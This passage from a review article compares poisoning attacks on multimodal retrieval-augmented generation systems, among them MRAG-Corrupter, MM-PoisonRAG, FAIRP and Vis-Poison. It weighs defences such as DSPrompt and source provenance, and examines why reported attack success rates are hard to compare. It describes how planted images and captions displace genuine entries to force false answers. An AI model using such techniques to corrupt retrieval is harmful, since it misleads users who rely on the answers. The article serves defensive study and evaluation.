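| MM-PoisonRAG global, WebQA | 87.0% | 38.0% | 0.6% | 80.2% |
| MRAG-Corrupter matched pairs, InfoSeek | 60.0% | 58.0% | 12.0% | 70.0% |

DSPrompt reduced attack success more than RoCLIP did in all four rows. On Places365, a collection of scene photographs, the poisoned entries' average similarity to the question fell from 0.68 to 0.53, while the genuine entries' average fell only from 0.67 to 0.64. The InfoSeek result is less precise because it is based on 50 questions, so 12% is six successful attacks.

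The attackers in the final tests did not know about DSPrompt, because Liu and colleagues reused poisoned entries made under each attack's original settings without retuning them for the altered retriever. Ju and colleagues found that FAIRP's pictures rarely worked on a retriever they weren't tuned for, so part of DSPrompt's success may come simply from changing the encoder, rather than from making it harder to fool. Training against fresh attacks gives some reason to expect real robustness, but the training attacker took only 20 steps per picture, compared with 300 for the matched pairs. Liu and colleagues did not test DSPrompt against an attacker who has a copy of the defended retriever and also takes 300 steps.

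The comparison with RoCLIP is also uneven. In the first two rows, the team used a stronger version of PoisonedEye that was designed to get past RoCLIP but not DSPrompt. RoCLIP still did better in those rows than the PoisonedEye paper reported.

DSPrompt's effect on honest questions varies by collection. On the first two collections, nearly every answer that did not give the attacker's reply matched the clean system's answer. At least 19% of answers on WebQA and at least 18% on InfoSeek matched neither. Some of these may differ only in wording, but the relevance of the entries retrieved on WebQA also fell to 69.5% of the original, as measured by the unaltered encoder. These figures do not measure accuracy, because the team compared answers with the clean system's answers and not with the correct ones.

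Liu and colleagues' defence increased the time per question from 3.6 to 6.7 seconds in their own timings, although they say it adds no overhead to retrieval. RoCLIP took 11.1 seconds.

DSPrompt has no obvious way to stop Vis-Poison. An edited photograph of a pub is still relevant to a question about that pub, and L_anchor trains the retriever to keep relevant pictures where they were. The same applies to a genuine photograph with a false caption, unless the retriever has learned to recognise suspicious wording. The training poison contained commands and copied questions, so the retriever may have learned this to some extent. Liu and colleagues did not test either attack.

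### Controlling the sources

All the defences so far work on a collection that may already contain poisoned entries. An operator can also try to keep such entries out by recording where each entry came from, admitting only trusted sources, and reviewing entries before adding them. *Securing RAG* (2025), an overview of risks and countermeasures, accordingly covers data preparation and storage first, then the language model.

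*Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) tests a three-layer defence on a text system, an assistant for UK building regulations. The assistant is built on LightRAG, which searches both text and a graph of facts extracted from it. In some tests, the defence reduced attack success to zero by filtering entries according to their origin and refusing to answer, without recognising any false content. A defence that refuses every question would also score zero, so the thesis argues that researchers must report refusals and lost accuracy along with attack success.

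Attackers could also poison the graph, which succeeded on 22 of 150 targets. False descriptions from the graph reached the generator by a route that none of the three layers inspected. Images can go unchecked in the same way in a multimodal system that checks only text.

Filtering by origin suits building regulations because an official body publishes the authoritative version. Wikipedia has no equivalent, and a rule that accepts everything from it would also accept poisoned edits. The operator therefore needs to know which revision of the page an entry came from, who made the last change and how long it has stood. Wikimedia's revert-risk scores and a delay before loading new revisions would help, though neither catches a false claim that editors have accepted. For a picture, the operator would also need the file's own upload history, since the article's history doesn't show changes to the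 file.

Records of origin could also make voting more useful. If five entries come from the same new account or website, the system could count them as one vote, so an attacker would need five apparently independent sources to get five votes. This would work less well against attackers who already control many accounts, and it would undercount a museum that has uploaded several genuine photographs of the same object. After an attack, an operator who finds one poisoned entry can also use the records to look for others from the same source and delete them.

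Limiting retrieval to a smaller trusted collection reduces coverage. If an operator keeps only articles that experienced editors have reviewed, the first subjects to disappear will probably be obscure ones, where a model most needs retrieval. Reviewing 2 million articles by hand isn't practical, but an operator could review only those that have changed recently or that suddenly start ranking first for many questions.

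Government guidance has started to cover these choices. On November 17, 2026, France's national cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, published *Recommandations de sécurité pour un système d'IA générative à enrichissement contextuel (RAG)*, a security guide for RAG systems. It addresses confidentiality, integrity and availability, and how a system accesses, selects and uses external sources. A planted false answer is an attack on integrity, while MM-PoisonRAG's global attack, which makes a system useless for nearly every question, is closer to an attack on availability. ANSSI warns that attackers have already used some of the published attacks on RAG components. Its general guide from 2024, *Security recommandations for a generative AI system*, excluded data quality from its scope.

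## How far the reported success rates can be compared

The headline success rates are 98% for MRAG-Corrupter, 77.6% for FAIRP and 56.8% for MM-PoisonRAG's local attack. An operator choosing among these defences cannot tell from the figures alone which attack is most dangerous, because a success rate depends on the test as well as the attack. In tests on text, PoisonedRAG produced the target answer for 97% of questions when its designers ran it and for 62% when Zhang and colleagues retested it. Its success rate was 2% against the image search that Spa-VLM targets, and 0% when Liu and colleagues ran it against fused search on InfoSeek.

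The table lists the conditions under which each attack achieved a prominent result. The numbers of planted and retrieved entries are per query unless noted otherwise.

| Attack and result | What is searched with what | Collection and size | Queries | Planted / retrieved | What the attacker knows | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, 97% | Question → text | Wikipedia passages, 2,681,468 | 100 | 5 / 5 | Question | Target answer appears in the output |
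| MRAG-Corrupter, 98% | Photograph and question → image-text pairs | InfoSeek, 481,782 | 50 | 5 / 3 | Question and exact photograph | Target answer |
| Spa-VLM, 87% | Photograph → pictures, then text | Encyclopedic-VQA, 2 million | Ten samples of 200 | 5 / 5 | Question, similar photographs, retriever, reranker | Target answer |
| MM-PoisonRAG local, 56.8% | Question → pictures | MultimodalQA, 230 at most | 125 | 1 / 1 | Question, retriever | Exact match with target answer |
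| MM-PoisonRAG global, 0% accuracy | Question → pictures | WebQA, about 5,000 at most | 1,261 | 1 for all queries / 2 | All questions and all three models | Fall in correct answers |
| M3Att, 8.78-point loss | Medical image → medical images | Five medical datasets | Test part of each dataset | 40 for all queries / 1 | Similar images, retriever | Fall in score |
| MM-MEPA, 91% | Question → pictures and captions | MultimodalQA images | About 200 | 1 / 1 | Question, correct answer, description of the picture | Answer appears in the false caption |
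| Vis-Poison, 40% to 65% | Question → pictures or their captions | COCO or Flickr30k, 30,000 | 1,260 | 1 / 1 | Question, correct answer | Target answer, with the poisoned picture ranked first |
| One Pic, 100% | Question → page screenshots | 1,000 pages | 1, in 15 runs | 1 / 1 | Question, retriever, generator | Poisoned page ranked first |
| FAIRP, 77.6% | Photograph and question → image-text pairs | InfoSeek, 481,782 | 1,000, of which 35 to 262 count | 3 / 3 | Question, exact photograph, retriever, captioner | Any wrong answer, if the clean system was right |

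Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, set out two conditions that together justify comparing attack success rates. The rates must estimate quantities that are worth comparing, and each test must measure its quantity accurately. Their examples are jailbreaks. In one published comparison, a new jailbreak scored 89% and an older one 31%, but the new one had 392 attempts at each request and the older one had a single attempt. Even an attack that works only once in 100 attempts will probably succeed at least once in 392:

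1 − 0.99³⁹² ≈ 0.98

The three headline success rates measure different things. The 98% is the share of 50 questions that received the false answer the attacker chose. The 77.6% is an average share of selected questions that received any wrong answer, and the 56.8% comes from a different kind of search. The attacks also have different requirements. MRAG-Corrupter's attacker needs the user's exact photograph but no access to the models, while MM-PoisonRAG's needs the retriever's parameters but no photograph.

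Papers also measure retrieval success differently. If one poisoned entry takes one of the three retrieval places for every query, the rate is 33% by Liu and colleagues' measure and 100% by Ju and colleagues'.

### Planted entries and retrieved places

Researchers often stress how small a share of the collection an attacker has to poison. Five pairs in 481,782 is about 0.001%. One picture in MM-PoisonRAG's MultimodalQA collection is at least 0.4%, roughly 400 times as much, yet that attack has the lower success rate. The share is a poor guide to success because most of a collection has little chance of being retrieved for any given question. Comparing the number of planted entries with the number of retrieval slots they have to fill is more informative.

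Suppose that each planted entry independently has an 80% chance of outranking all the genuine ones. If the system retrieves one entry and the attacker plants one, the planted entry is retrieved 80% of the time. If the system retrieves three and the attacker plants five, planted entries fill all three places 94% of the time, because two of the five can fail. In practice, entries written for the same question tend to succeed or fail together, so the real advantage of planting five is smaller.

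Liu and colleagues measured this effect indirectly when they tested duplicate removal. The filter left only one mismatched pair for three retrieval places, and answer success fell from 98% to 54% on InfoSeek and from 96% to 78% on OVEN. With one planted entry, MRAG-Corrupter's rate on InfoSeek is slightly below MM-PoisonRAG's 56.8%. These similar rates don't show that the two attacks are equally strong, because MM-PoisonRAG's entry, once retrieved, had no genuine entry beside it. When Liu and colleagues planted ten pairs per question instead of five, success stayed near 100% for every number of retrieved entries they tried.

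### Genuine competitors

The size of a collection is only a rough guide to how hard it is to poison. Liu and colleagues also tested a simpler attack that perturbs a picture to resemble the user's photograph. Its entries made up 19% of those retrieved on InfoSeek and 63% on OVEN. OVEN is about 30% smaller, which is unlikely to explain a threefold difference. The genuine entries in InfoSeek were probably closer to the queries. MRAG-Corrupter's mismatched pairs made up all the retrieved entries in both collections, so testing only that attack would not have revealed the difference.

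Liang and colleagues varied size and content separately. The table shows how often the planted picture ranked first when Llama 4 Scout wrote the captions.

| Ordinary pictures in the collection | COCO | Flickr30k |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 81.1% | 91.4% |
| 10,000 | 65.1% | 75.1% |
| 30,000 | 57.2% | 67.0% |

Making the collection thirty times larger lowered the rate by about 24 percentage points, while the choice of collection made a difference of about 10 points at any size. Both collections hold everyday photographs that seldom show the subject of the question. MM-PoisonRAG's collection has very few pictures but always includes the right one, so a 60% retrieval rate there doesn't mean the same as 60% in either of the other two.

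### Which questions count

Researchers often leave some questions out before they calculate a rate. Ha and colleagues kept 125 of 229 MultimodalQA questions and 1,261 of 2,511 WebQA questions, all of which two models had answered wrongly without retrieval. The local attack succeeded on 71 of the 125. If it failed on all the excluded questions, its rate over the full set would be 31%, and if it succeeded on all of them, 76%:

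71 / 229 ≈ 0.31 and (71 + 104) / 229 ≈ 0.76

FAIRP's filter is stricter because it also requires the clean system to answer correctly, and its 77.6% success rate corresponds to about 11% of all queries. Vis-Poison's rates exclude the 27% of questions for which the attacker failed to make a suitable picture. MRAG-Corrupter mentions no such filter, but its 50 questions were probably easier than average.

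FAIRP's filter isolates the damage to answers that depended on retrieval, but an operator who wants to know how many users an attack would affect needs the rate over all questions.

The system's accuracy before an attack also limits how often the attack can succeed, because a generator that often misreads genuine evidence may misread false evidence too. On InfoSeek, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 96% of questions correctly before the attack and gave MRAG-Corrupter's target answer to 98% afterwards. In the configuration for which MM-PoisonRAG reports a 56.8% success rate, the system answered 59.2% of questions correctly before the attack. On WebQA, the same configuration answered 26.0% correctly before the attack and gave the target answer to 23.0% afterwards.

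The three results look much more alike when measured against how accurately each system could answer from genuine evidence. This comparison is rough because an attacker can state a false answer more plainly than the true one appears in a genuine entry. Ha and colleagues attribute MM-PoisonRAG's low success on WebQA to the genuine entry that the generator receives alongside the false one, but it may also reflect the generator's much lower accuracy on WebQA even without an attack.

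### How precise the rates are

Small tests add uncertainty. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) cites earlier work warning that small evaluations of language models give wide intervals and unreliable comparisons. If an attack succeeds on a share p of n questions, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n)

For 49 successes in 50, this gives a range of 94% to 102%, which is impossible. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. With z = 1.96, its two ends are

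(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

| Result | Successes | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| MRAG-Corrupter, mismatched pairs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 49 of 50 | 90% to 100% |
| MRAG-Corrupter, matched pairs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47 of 50 | 84% to 98% |
| MM-PoisonRAG local, highest rate | 71 of 125 | 48% to 65% |
| Vis-Poison, highest rate | 824 of 1,260 | 63% to 68% |
| One Pic, poisoned page first with ColPali | 8 of 15 | 30% to 75% |

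The intervals for 98% and 56.8% are far apart, so chance alone can't explain the difference. With this generator, MRAG-Corrupter's two variants differ by only two questions, which could easily be due to chance.

The intervals assume that the questions are independent and of the kind the attacker would face, and the real uncertainty is often larger. All eight generators in MRAG-Corrupter's test answered the same 50 questions, so their 400 answers provide less information than answers to 400 different questions would. One Pic's 15 runs all used one question, so even its wide interval understates the uncertainty for other questions. In FAIRP's test, as few as 35 queries qualified for some combinations of models. A success rate of 27 in 35, or 77%, would have an interval of 61% to 88%.

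Many published success rates are also the highest of several results. MM-PoisonRAG's 56.8% comes from a system without a reranker. With a reranker, the same attack on the same 125 questions succeeded 47.2% or 48.8% of the time, depending on whether the reranker read the captions. The highest of several noisy results tends to be higher than the result of repeating the same test.

### The independent benchmark and later retests

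One way to avoid these differences is to test several attacks under the same conditions. Baseline comparisons in the attack papers do this only partly, because the researchers chose the conditions for the new attack. Yang and colleagues couldn't use most multimodal attacks as baselines for M3Att because those attacks require the attacker to know the query, so they adapted LIAR, an attack on text systems. Ju and colleagues adapted image-text attacks, but for a test system that discarded the attacker's text.

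Zhang and colleagues, who were not promoting an attack of their own, compared 13 attacks and seven defences on five text collections and ten expanded versions of them, which added passages with correct answers. The added passages cut PoisonedRAG's success rate on Natural Questions from 62% to as little as 3%. Tests on the original collections alone would not have shown how much the attack depended on having few correct passages to compete with.

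The benchmark's multimodal part is smaller and includes MRAG-Corrupter and versions of text attacks that Zhang and colleagues extended to image-text pairs. When they reran the mismatched variant on InfoSeek, success ranged from 68% to 96% across six models, compared with 96% to 100% across eight models in the original test. The rerun confirms that the attack can work well when other researchers run it, but it may be less consistent than the original results indicated.

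The benchmark also covers agents, which are language models that carry out tasks in several steps and retrieve information along the way. AgentPoison, an attack designed for agents, and RAG attacks adapted for agents both had high success rates. Zhang and colleagues found that the agents' extra complexity did not stop the attacks, because retrieval still depended mainly on similarity to the query.

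Later retests come from studies that propose their own methods. The DSPrompt team measured a 60% success rate for MRAG-Corrupter's matched variant, compared with an average of 90% in the original study. The retest used a weaker perturbation, but this explains little of the difference. Liu and colleagues originally let each colour value change by up to 32 of 255 levels, twice the retest's limit. When they lowered the limit to 16 levels, the attack still succeeded 88% of the time with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and at 8 levels it succeeded 74% of the time.

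*Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of threats and defences, tabulates representative poisoning attacks with the models each team tested but without success rates. Leaving the rates out is sensible because the tests differ so much. A shared multimodal test would need a common set of questions, with results for one planted entry and for several, on collections where few genuine entries compete with the planted ones and on collections where many do.

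### Automatic judges

Researchers usually leave it to a program to decide whether an answer counts as a success. Chouldechova and colleagues show how its mistakes bias the result. If a is the true success rate, T is the share of real successes that the judge recognises and F is the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes, the expected measured rate is

T·a + F·(1 − a)

In their example, the actual attack success rate is 50% on each of two systems, and the judge correctly assesses 80% of each system's answers. However, the measured success rates are 46% and 60%, because the judge makes different kinds of mistakes on the two systems. A judge's overall accuracy is therefore not enough to make a comparison between systems or attacks fair.

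MM-MEPA's success measure shows how large F can be. With SigLIP on WebQA, the system retrieved the false caption for 11.4% of questions, but the measured success rate with BLIP-2 was 25.4%. Even if the attack succeeded every time the system retrieved the caption, the measure must have counted at least 16% of the remaining questions as successes:

(0.254 − 0.114) / (1 − 0.114) ≈ 0.16

Ju and colleagues scored the same FAIRP answers in two ways, with fixed rules and with a language model. With UniIR as the retriever, average success was 92.6% under the fixed rules and 85.1% under the language model. The two methods also selected different qualifying questions, so the gap is not due only to disagreement about individual answers. In one test of the category version, scoring with the language model gave a success rate 13 percentage points higher than scoring with the fixed rules.

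The same model sometimes has several roles in a test. In MRAG-Corrupter's test, GPT-4o wrote the false passages, revised them until it gave the target answer when reading them, judged the final answers and was one of the eight victims. With mismatched pairs, the attack's success rate against GPT-4o was 98%, the same as the average, so there is no obvious sign that GPT-4o's multiple roles favoured the attack. Ha and colleagues used exact matching on MultimodalQA, which avoids the bias of a model acting as judge but can miss a target answer expressed in different words.

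### Older models and live systems

Most of these rates were measured on models that newer ones have since replaced. MRAG-Corrupter tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, among others, and MM-PoisonRAG used LLaVA and Qwen-VL-Chat. A newer generator might reject more false claims, but it would also answer more questions without retrieval. The method that Ha and colleagues used filters out such questions, so it would leave a smaller and harder set. The success rate on that set could rise even if the attack affected fewer users overall.

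Vis-Poison's tests on 2026 models give little reason to expect that greater knowledge alone will protect models from poisoning. GPT-5.4 answered 55.8% of the questions correctly without a picture, the most of the six generators tested. Poisoned pictures overrode 64.9% of those correct answers, the second-highest rate of the six. These results are for edited photographs and are weaker evidence about false text, which a model may treat differently.

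In the main multimodal tests, researchers built their own pipelines, usually with one fixed collection. A live assistant may reword the question, search several sources and compare what it finds. Two experiments come closer to this, although both still used a single collection. In one, the merged search over several rewordings reduced FAIRP's average success to 60.1%. In the other, which used only 20 questions, Liu and colleagues combined three entries found by picture with three found by text. Success fell from 100% to 85% for mismatched pairs and from 95% to 65% for matched pairs, but accuracy without an attack also fell, from 95% to 60%.

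A second source could protect users by supplying genuine entries that the attacker doesn't control, but it could also give the attacker another place to plant false ones. The effect would depend on how the assistant weighs the sources, which tests on a single collection don't measure. Live chatbots and search summaries have repeated hoaxes, which shows that planted pages can reach users. These cases don't provide a success rate, because nobody knows how many similar attempts failed.
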